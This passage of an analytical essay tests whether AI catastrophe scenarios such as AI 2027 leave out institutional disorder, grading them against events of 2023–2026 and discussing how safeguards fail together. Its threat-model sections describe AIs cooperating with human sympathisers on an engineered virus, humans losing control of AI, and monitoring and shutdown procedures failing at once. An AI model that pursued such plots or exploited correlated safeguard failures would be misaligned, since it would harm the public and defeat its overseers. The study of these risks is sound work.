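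Hindsight makes the planners look worse. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, but gave different people different endings. They tended to think the ending they were given had been likely from the start. Someone who knows about the Superdome will similarly find it obvious that Pam should have covered command and control. In 2004 it was one of many subjects the planners could have covered in eight days. They made time for displaced schoolchildren, whom nobody had planned for, and Katrina displaced almost exactly as many as they had projected.

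The inquiries also had biases. Democratic leaders in the House refused to appoint members to the committee on Katrina, so Republicans ran an investigation that judged a Democratic governor and mayor as well as a Republican administration. Responders who review their own work may instead understate the disorder. The National Academies note that American after-action reports follow no standard method, and that worries about liability can limit what they reveal. A researcher who compares plans with such reports might therefore find too much disorder or too little, depending on who wrote the report.

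### Plans that worked

The best example of a successful plan is Louisiana's evacuation plan for Katrina. When Hurricane Ivan approached in 2004, the state's southernmost parishes tried to evacuate at the same time as New Orleans, causing enormous traffic jams. The state then rewrote its plan, using lessons from Pam. The southern parishes would leave first, and the police would turn both sides of the main highways into outbound lanes. Before Katrina, Blanco phoned the governor of Mississippi to agree on the roads that crossed into his state. The same governor and many of the same agencies that later failed at the Superdome carried out the evacuation. About 1.2 million people left in 48 hours, and officials at every level called the plan a success.

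One difference is that the traffic plan dealt with a failure everybody had just seen, so no one had to be persuaded that parishes might get in each other's way. The idea for rescuing people from the flood, which came from Pam, worked only in part. Boats and helicopters took people to patches of high ground, where another group was supposed to collect them. *Hurricane Pam* reports that many people then waited for days without food or water because nobody had arranged the buses.

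Taiwan also learned from a recent failure. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the national government and the city of Taipei quarrelled over how to handle an infected hospital. Taiwan then created a national command centre for epidemics with clear legal powers. It activated the centre's epidemic command on 20 January 2020, before it had confirmed a case of COVID-19, and recorded seven deaths from the disease that year. The command centre doesn't fully explain the low death toll, because Taiwan is an island and could close its borders.

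A low death toll isn't enough to show that a plan was good. Cyclone Pam, a real storm unrelated to the Louisiana exercise, hit Vanuatu in March 2015. According to *Cyclone Pam in Vanuatu*, the United Nations had unconfirmed reports of 44 deaths in one province, but the final figure for the whole country was 11. Either good preparation or mistaken early reports could explain that gap.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley had a plan that allowed for other people's mistakes. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its head of security, Rick Rescorla, decided that employees couldn't rely on the authorities to get them out, and made them practise evacuating by the stairs. On 11 September 2001, after the first plane hit the North Tower, an announcement told people in the South Tower to stay where they were. Rescorla ignored it and started the evacuation. All but 13 of Morgan Stanley's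 roughly 2,700 employees there survived. The dead included Rescorla, who had gone back up to look for stragglers.

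## AI scenarios compared with events from 2023 to 2026

The best-known AI scenarios give dates only a few years ahead, so readers can check them fairly soon. By late 2026 several people had graded *AI 2027* and two earlier forecasts. Most counted how many predictions had come true, which can't show whether the writers left out institutional disorder. A better test for that is to start with what institutions did and check whether the scenarios included it.

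### How people have graded the scenarios

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with *AI 2027*, so a grade of 0.5 means that it moved half as fast as predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

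The overall figure of about 65 per cent depends on how they averaged the predictions. Averaging by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less important than the other categories.

Scores also depend on the starting estimate. The lowest score, 17 per cent, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift was in early 2025. They said uplift had then grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower base.

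They also reviewed the scenario passage by passage and judged most of its unmeasurable predictions to be on pace. Their main correction about institutions was to the race between American companies. The scenario puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now thought the real lead was two months at most. *AI 2027 Response* makes a related criticism, that the scenario overlooks the other big American companies, whose political influence would make it harder to nationalise AI.

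In April 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, a total of 27, or 51 per cent. Of the rest, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The success rate is 61 per cent without the untestable predictions, and 87 per cent without the untestable and emerging ones. The person who runs the tracker noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true faster than predictions about what AI can do.

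FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is a less formal review by a forecasting firm that worked on the timelines behind the scenario. The reviewer found the story far-fetched in 2025, but a year later thought much of it was uncomfortably close to real events, especially the American government's actions. The review sets quotations from the scenario beside news stories, and the reviewer admits that this does not measure accuracy. The review is also a little careless, since it places a passage about Pentagon contracts in early 2026 when the scenario puts it in late 2026, and it presents some paraphrases as quotations.

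In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him year by year. Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI systems that write notes to themselves before answering, training runs costing over $100 million, and American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected those in 2024 and they came in 2022. He overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet so thoroughly that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate technology by 2026.

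The third widely graded forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. A scorecard from mid-2026 covers eight of its predictions. Three were on track, including huge investment in computing. The prediction that freely available models would fall far behind was wrong. Two were still open, including a formal government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, and two were too early to judge. *How did Leo do*, Jamie Harris's evaluation from March 2026, lists revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest figure so far was $60 billion. When a reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad, Harris agreed that the rating looked harsh.

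Later gradings disagree about the speed of progress. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the same three shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, the acceleration had surprised even them. Lifland and colleagues noted that their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given it a probability of under 4 per cent.

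Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, had underestimated AI the most, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. A month later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about *AI 2027*, calculating that its curve implies tasks more than 110 times as long as those that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI and Google. Both can be right, because Naam compared one curve with everyday work inside two companies, while Todd compared many people's forecasts with progress in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, overestimated progress on SWE-bench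 but expected only about half of the revenue that the leading companies earned.

### Why leaving out disorder can improve a score

A typical grading of a scenario estimates the share of its predictions that came true, which computer scientists call precision. The hypothesis about disorder concerns what they call recall, the share of the period's important events that the writer predicted.

A writer can raise a scenario's precision (the share of its predictions that come true) by cutting predictions, even if this lowers its recall (the share of important events it predicted). For example, a draft might make 60 predictions, ten of them about feuds, leaks and blunders. If four of those ten come true, along with 40 of the other 50, and 100 important events happen in all, the draft's precision is 44/60, or 73 per cent, and its recall is 44 per cent. If the writer cuts all ten predictions about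 disorder, precision rises to 80 per cent, which earns her a better grade, but recall falls to 40 per cent.

The *Situational Awareness* scorecard acknowledges part of this problem. Concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard leans towards quantities and away from the strategic claims that may matter more. But even a scorecard that graded the strategic claims perfectly could not assess claims that Aschenbrenner never made.

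A grader can notice a missing event in one case, when the writer predicted that nothing of the kind would happen. *AI 2027* claimed that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as some chatbots' threats and insults in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample, though they weren't sure how far users had provoked it. If the scenario had not mentioned such incidents, Grok's behaviour would not have counted against it.

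The interview about *What 2026 Looks Like* shows that even a frank review can overlook institutional events. Kokotajlo attributes his failed prediction of separate internets partly to the actions of particular people and companies. He had expected technology companies to keep moderating political speech from a left-wing standpoint and their opponents to build rival platforms. Instead, Musk bought Twitter, and some of the companies changed sides and supported Donald Trump. The story loses a mark for its prediction about propaganda but not for leaving out the purchase. Collier and Kokotajlo also discuss 2023 without mentioning that OpenAI dismissed its chief executive that year.

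### Twelve institutional events

The reversed test begins with a list of twelve events. Each concerns who controls an AI company, what the company may build, release or sell, or whether its procedures work. The list includes decisions that went as planned, because a list of only scandals would make any scenario look too orderly.

The earliest event is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). In the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had acted in a hurry and did not warn important stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. WilmerHale thought the board had the right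 to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

Several people then changed sides. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's account based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes two of them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and later signed the staff's letter demanding his return. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about how Altman managed the company, but was the first to sign it. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati also used her position as interim chief executive to push for Altman's return. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Within three days, the board had appointed two successors to Altman, and both had turned against it.

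Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had stayed away, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. But *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in sworn testimony a month earlier, she accused him of wrongly telling her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no, which shows that a safety procedure can depend on whether two executives believe each other.

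Three more events involve Anthropic and the American government. FutureSearch recounts that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. By February 2026 the two were in open conflict because Anthropic refused to accept some of the Pentagon's terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally used for companies with ties to a foreign adversary, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon also threatened to make Anthropic remove safety guardrails under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. Federal judge Rita Lin blocked the label as illegal retaliation for criticising the government.

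Four months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order, also issued in June, had set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models and stated that the scheme was not a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now had a licensing requirement in practice.

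In other cases companies followed a safety procedure, or something close to one. During 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both moved to higher categories in their own safety frameworks because their models might help someone make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a model called Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave it to about 40 organisations to help them defend their systems. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI shelved a model planned for release in October after it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI does what its developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve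 security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cybersecurity tests that were meant to run in a simulation. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, so they reached other organisations' real systems.

The last three are lawsuits. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit origins. In June Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had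 formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

### Which of them had a precedent in a scenario

The table compares these events with five texts: *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), *Situational Awareness* (2024), *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) and *AI 2027* (2025). It compares each event only with texts published before it. A close match means that the same kind of organisation does the same kind of thing for roughly the same reason in both the text and the event. A broad match means that only the general kind of action is the same. No second reader has checked these judgements or those in the earlier table of disorder in scenarios.

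| Date | Event | Nearest earlier passage | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, then takes him back | None | None |
| 2025 | Two companies move to higher categories for biological risk | *AI 2027*: company assures the government that its model will refuse to help terrorists | Broad |
| Jul 2025 | Anthropic signs a Pentagon contract | *AI 2027*: Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading company | Close |
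| Feb 2026 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a risk, and a judge blocks the label | *AI 2027*: company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety | Broad |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic limits a model to about 40 organisations | *AI 2027*: company keeps a dangerous model from the public | Close |
| May 2026 | Jury rejects Musk's suit against OpenAI | None | None |
| Jun 2026 | Judge dismisses xAI's suit against OpenAI | None | None |
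| Jun–Jul 2026 | Government makes Anthropic withdraw two models, which then return | *AI 2027*: government tightens its control of the leading company | Broad |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Anthropic discloses that simulated tests reached the internet | None | None |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI shelves a model after alignment tests | *AI 2027*, hopeful ending: committee restricts an AI that seems misaligned | Close |
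| Sep 2026 | Subscribers sue four companies over a slowdown | None | None |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic delays a training run | *AI 2027*, hopeful ending: company slows down after a vote | Broad |

*AI 2027* has a matching passage for seven of the twelve events, a good record for a story that critics called science fiction. It predicted that the American government would buy from AI companies and then try to control them. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that people would become afraid of AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, and hacking was the reason for restricting Mythos Preview. *Situational Awareness* also predicted that the government would get much more involved, and *Catastrophe through Chaos* predicted confusion between companies and the military over who was in control.

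The scenario puts the Pentagon contracts in late 2026, the withheld model in January 2027 and the removal of safety sympathisers in May 2027. Comparable real events came about nine to eighteen months earlier, even though AI was improving more slowly than the scenario had assumed. A threat model in which governments begin to quarrel with AI companies only once AI is extremely capable may therefore place the start of these conflicts too late.

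The three close matches are all orderly events: a contract, a restricted release and a failed test that stopped a release. Excluding the lawsuits, the list has five orderly events, of which three have a close match and two a broad one. Of the four disorderly events (the dismissal, the label, the withdrawn models and the misconfigured tests), two have a broad match and two have none. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the sample is very small. If order made no difference, all three close matches would still be orderly events about 12 per cent of the time.

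The result depends on whether the lawsuits count as orderly or disorderly. If they count as disorderly, because two of them grew out of a feud between Musk and Altman, all five orderly events have some match in the scenarios, but only two of the seven disorderly ones do. If they count as orderly, because judges and a jury followed the rules, five of eight orderly events and two of four disorderly ones have a match, which nearly closes the gap.

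The missing lawsuits are better evidence of why writers leave things out. A writer who filters for plausibility has no reason to omit lawsuits, since readers easily believe that American companies sue each other. Yet courts barely appear in *AI 2027*, even though it includes a leak, congressional subpoenas and a vote on the future of humanity. Lawsuits last for years, involve many people and often change nothing, so they are tedious to put in a story. Their omission suggests that the writers were keeping things simple, as the rival explanation predicts.

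Simplicity could also explain where the disorder in *AI 2027* falls. The leak, the subpoenas and the idea of replacing the chief executive all come in October 2027. In the chapters covering mid-2025 to the end of 2026, the nearest things to institutional disorder are slow procurement at the Pentagon and a change of mind by China's leader. Over the same months, the real US government signed a contract with Anthropic, blacklisted it, threatened it, lost in court and forced it to withdraw two models. But the chapters are short, and *AI 2027* says they are based largely on extending trends in computing power and test scores. That method would leave out a quarrel between a defence secretary and a supplier, however believable the quarrel was.

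### Where real companies were more careful

Two of the matches come from the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. A scenario with two endings is easier to match, because it covers both a company that stops and one that carries on. In the main ending, the company's leaders refuse to pause. If only that ending counted, OpenAI's shelved model would no longer be a close match and Anthropic's delay would count against the scenario.

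On two occasions, real companies behaved better than the companies in the main scenario, which is evidence against the view that scenarios are always too kind to institutions. The comparison is a little unfair because the scenario describes a crisis in which the most advanced AI seems to be plotting against its makers, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making less dramatic decisions and had less to lose from a delay. Still, a company that shelves a model after a bad test result is following its own rules under commercial pressure, and a writer who assumed that no company would do that would have been wrong.

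FutureSearch's comparison has a similar problem with the Defense Production Act. The reviewer writes that the Pentagon threatened exactly what *AI 2027* describes. The scenario did name the right law, but it put the government and the leading company on the same side. In it, the White House plans to use the law to take data centres from weaker companies and give them to the leader, which wants the help. The Pentagon's actual threat was against a leading company, to make it drop its own safety rules.

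### How hindsight affects the coding

Whether two events match depends on how broadly the coder describes them. For example, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has a match in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* if the coder describes it as "the government gets involved with AI companies". It has at most a partial match as "the government punishes an AI company", and none as "the Pentagon blacklists an American company for refusing its terms, and a court overrules it". A coder who already knows both the scenario and the event can unknowingly choose the description that gives the answer she expects.

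Even precise predictions can be hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed clearly wrong after a run of AI proofs, but the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. Scores also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in public, has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 per cent if only full hits count and 57 per cent if each partial hit counts as half.

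Scenarios can also seem prophetic because they were written after the events they resemble. Boaz Barak's essay describes a panicked American government that blocks the release of new AI models, but it appeared in July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department's order, so it did not predict the order. In *AI 2027*, staff protests stop the White House from replacing a chief executive, which resembles what happened at OpenAI. But *AI 2027* was written after OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, and Kokotajlo was working there at the time. Neither of the table's two scenarios from before November 2023 includes anything like that episode. Writers seem willing to include a kind of disorder once they have seen it, like the officials in Louisiana who rewrote their traffic plan after one bad evacuation.

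The choice of events is the weakest part of the test. All twelve came from the news or a company's own announcements, so the list could not include feuds that nobody leaked or the hundreds of routine releases, meetings and safety checks that went smoothly. The share of disorderly events, four out of twelve, is therefore not an estimate of how often AI institutions are in disorder. The events also aren't independent, because eight of them involve Anthropic. This is partly because Anthropic publishes a lot about its own mistakes and decisions.

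A researcher could improve the coding with little extra work. One person who had not read the scenarios would write a short description of each event, and two others would separately search the scenarios for matches. The descriptions would include some invented events, such as a merger or a resignation. If the coders matched the invented events about as often as the real ones, the matches would show only that a long scenario contains something similar to almost any event.

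The list refutes the claim that AI scenarios contain no institutional trouble, since *AI 2027* anticipated a struggle between the government and AI companies in general terms. It gives weaker support to the claim that scenarios miss the disorderly details, and it can't show that anyone removed those details because they seemed unrealistic. Most of the feuds, leaks and political fights in *AI 2027* take place between May and December 2027, so a researcher could run a better test by fixing the rules for matching them to real events before then, which would prevent adjusting the rules to fit what happened.

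## Whether institutional disorder raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

Even if a better test confirmed that scenarios miss most of the disorder in real institutions, it would not show whether their estimates of danger are too high or too low. There are serious arguments in both directions, because disorder can block disastrous orders as well as warnings.

### Weaker AI, weaker defenders

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* criticizes AI catastrophe scenarios and also makes a claim about risk. The claim rests on three premises: an AI only has to beat the defenders it actually faces, those defenders respond badly to new technological threats, and developers will build moderately capable systems before overwhelming ones. If all three are true, a catastrophe could come sooner, and from a weaker AI, than scenarios with competent defenders suggest.

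In the post's main example, AIs slightly more capable than people work with human sympathisers on an engineered virus. The work is slow and takes many experiments, and some of it appears on public blogs. The people who care can't stop it, because everyone with the power to do so is busy, unconvinced or taking part. The AIs don't need a brilliant plan because their opponents keep making basic mistakes.

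A commenter replied that incompetence would hamper AI research too, because research depends on a lot of things working. The commenter described an alternative in which AI-written scams, viruses and faulty code make the internet almost unusable. Backdoors in common software steal computing power, nobody knows which chip designs to trust, and chip production mostly stops. This would be a disaster, but there would be survivors, and no laboratory would be able to build anything more dangerous.

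Disorder among would-be attackers can also make their plots fail. Suppose a plot has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the plotters manage each step with probability 0.9, the whole plot succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If they are disorganised and manage each step with probability 0.7, it succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time. Disorder does most damage to whichever side needs more people to do the right thing in the right order, and that can be the attackers.

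The reply is weaker when applied to the companies. A company can be good at training AI and bad at security, because customers notice a poor model within days, while poor security may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. OpenAI, for example, went on building stronger models after its leadership crisis of November 2023. The low-competence argument therefore requires companies to be incompetent only in some areas, which is easier to believe than incompetence at everything. But its examples are mostly small accidents that people noticed and stopped, so they don't show that defenders would fail against a threat that was visibly killing people.

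### Many dangers at once

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn expects at least one country to go from AI that transforms the economy to AI far beyond human ability within six months to three years, with no institution prepared for it. In his scenario, five dangers become serious at the same time: war between countries, misuse, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and an AI that nobody controls. Failing to prevent any one of them is enough for a catastrophe, even if nobody acts stupidly.

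If each of the five dangers had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If confusion and haste raised the chance of each danger to 15 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 56 per cent. But that assumes the dangers are independent, and they probably aren't, because the same race drives all of them. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they always occurred together, the total would also be 10 per cent. Treating the dangers as independent therefore overstates the total risk, unless one danger makes another more likely than the separate estimates allowed for.

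Readers of the post mainly questioned whether society would stay passive. One said Hobbhahn had assumed there would be no warning shot, meaning an accident bad enough to make people change course. Hobbhahn answered that by then, even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits of AI. The reader thought dozens of deaths in one incident would alarm the public, but admitted that the political result was hard to predict, since French voters accepted nuclear power after Chernobyl while Italian and German voters turned against it. Another reader suspected that a skilful actor could build up small agreements between rivals, though history made this seem unlikely.

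Hobbhahn also thought it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some evidence against that, but six weeks is short compared with the transition he describes, and he could fairly reply that the race continued.

### One cause, several failures

Developers try to make AI safe by using several safeguards, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the probability that all ten fail is still 10 per cent, so nine of them add no protection.

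Disorder can make safeguards fail together even if their technology has nothing in common. Suppose a company has a monitoring tool, a team that reviews alarms and a procedure for shutting a system down, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger arrives during a disordered period, when each safeguard fails 60 per cent of the time. The probability that all three fail becomes

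0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.0009 + 0.0216 = 0.0225.

This is more than 22 times the first estimate, and 96 per cent of it comes from the disordered periods, so even a perfect description of the calm periods would leave out nearly all the danger.

She might object that her 10 per cent came from experience and already included some bad periods. For the average to be 10 per cent, each safeguard must then fail only about 4.4 per cent of the time in calm periods. But the probability that all three fail is still about 0.022. Her estimate for each safeguard was right, but she was wrong to multiply the three estimates together.

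The figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If each safeguard failed 30 per cent of the time in a disordered period instead of 60, the total would be 0.0036. If one of the three kept working as usual because it didn't depend on the same people, the total would be 0.0045.

Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that poor maintenance and other organisational factors can defeat backup systems, and that analysts who neglect such links may underestimate the risk. After a fault, plant operators often argue that the backup is unaffected because it passed a test or has different parts. The NRC doesn't accept a successful test as proof, because the organisational weakness behind the first fault could still affect the backup. It also admits that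 its method is approximate and can overestimate risk. An earlier NRC notice describes a case from 1985, when the Davis-Besse plant lost both its main and auxiliary feedwater.

AI safeguards may share weaknesses even in a well-run company. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Three cheap ones shared almost all the weaknesses on their list: training a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on the guidance of a weaker supervisor. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses cost much more, and a company in a race would be reluctant to pay for them. The comparison is theoretical and, as they stress, exploratory.

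An orderly institution can also cause several safeguards to fail at once. If a chief executive wrongly decides that a system is safe, obedient staff will switch off the monitoring, stop the review and lift the access limits. In a company full of feuds, somebody might refuse. The calculation shows that a shared cause of failure is dangerous, and disorder is only one possible cause of that kind.

### Delay and exposure

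The main argument that disorder lowers risk starts from Max Harms's point that surprises tend to delay AI. In his essay for MIRI, he also explains that more time would help because researchers are already learning useful things about safety from existing models. He thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without a huge disaster or handing the planet over to AI.

Delay helps only if people use the time well, and disorder may prevent that. In the example with three safeguards, suppose a delay gives the company time to add a fourth. If all four were independent, the fourth would cut the probability of total failure by 90 per cent. If it also fails 60 per cent of the time in disordered periods, it cuts the probability by only 42 per cent, from 0.0225 to 0.013.

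Harms expects disorder to delay catastrophe a little, partly because managers will struggle to combine the work of huge numbers of AIs, but he still expects humans to lose control. In *AI 2027*, humans can't stop the AI by the end of 2027 because it is superintelligent, whereas in his version they can't stop it because they fail to coordinate.

Disorder can also expose a danger that a disciplined company would have hidden. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft "egregiously insufficient", that its human resources staff reprimanded him, and that OpenAI later fired him. The public knows about the memo because he fell out with the company and then gave an interview.

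But a company that leaks warnings may leak technical secrets too. In the low-competence post's scenario, such secrets reach groups with no interest in safety. Hobbhahn expects staff who change jobs to carry new methods between companies, keeping at least three companies within six months of one another, so that none feels able to slow down. Harms doubts that a leaked warning would achieve much. In *AI 2027*, a newspaper reports that a secret AI is out of control. Harms predicts that serious people would call the story exaggerated and that the president would be in the news for something else.

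### Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing.

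Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think the false alarm that Petrov had to judge came from sunlight that high clouds over a Montana missile base reflected into a satellite's sensors. The Sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up this way only near the equinox. The paper describes a flawed system that the Soviet Union had rushed into service, so disorder helped to cause the alarm. Petrov believed that investigators afterwards tried to blame him instead of the equipment.

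People disagree about how close this came to war. RFE/RL reports that in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations denied that one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, saying that any decision required confirmation from several sources. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so. But Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, reports that Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who studied the clouds, believes that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch and that false alarms were common. Several levels of command stood above him, and Soviet plans were to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing.

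According to the argument Chatham House sets out, Petrov mattered because a confirmed alarm could have led to a preliminary command that readied Soviet forces for launch. The timing was also bad. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought the danger was that Soviet leaders expected an American attack and might decide to strike first.

Accounts differ on whether Petrov improvised. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, in which case he saved lives by ignoring procedure. Forden and colleagues write that his centre was responsible for checking the satellites' warnings before forwarding them. If they are right, Petrov did his job well, and his decision is an example of an orderly institution working under pressure.

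### Arkhipov and the submarine

In the other famous case, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captain had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and breached the hull. The submarine was not built for tropical water, and men on such boats suffered extreme heat, equipment failures and a shortage of fresh water.

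The Americans dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The State Department had told Moscow about the signal, but the Soviet submarine commanders later said the message never reached them. Peace News writes that B-59 did receive it, though its crew could hardly tell a practice charge from a real one.

In the best-known account, by the signals intelligence officer Vadim Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was still underwater. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, persuaded him to surface instead. Peace News adds that Savitsky needed consent from both Arkhipov and a political officer to fire.

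Other submariners have said the most dangerous moment came later, after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft fired past it and dropped blinding flares. Savitsky believed he was under attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer with a searchlight was blocking the narrow way down from the tower. Arkhipov was still at the top, where he could see an American destroyer signalling an apology, and he called the captain back.

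Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, doesn't settle the matter. The National Security Archive (2022) considers it an implicit confirmation, because he said that a blinded captain could have dived by instinct and concluded that he was at war. He didn't mention his own part or say that the torpedo was nuclear, and he was angry that a journalist had published Orlov's story. None of the other known witnesses saw what happened on the tower.

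If Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent, a rule helped to prevent the launch, but if the searchlight prevented it, that was luck. In either case, an orderly submarine whose captain knew about the signal might not have come close to a launch. Anyone who credits disorder with the rescue should also count against it the missing message, the broken equipment and the panic.

### What survivors can learn

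Petrov and Arkhipov are famous because their crises ended well. If a similar officer had panicked and started a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to write about him. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives this kind of selection as a reason to think that people systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had also warned against concluding from the Earth's long survival that such events are rare.

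Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He imagines a survivor who studies the record of past eruptions, each of which could have ended life on Earth. Since the survivor can see only a history without a fatal eruption, eruptions may be more common than the record suggests. But long survival is also evidence that they are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the survivor can trust the record about as much as someone who tosses a coin many times can trust the count of heads.

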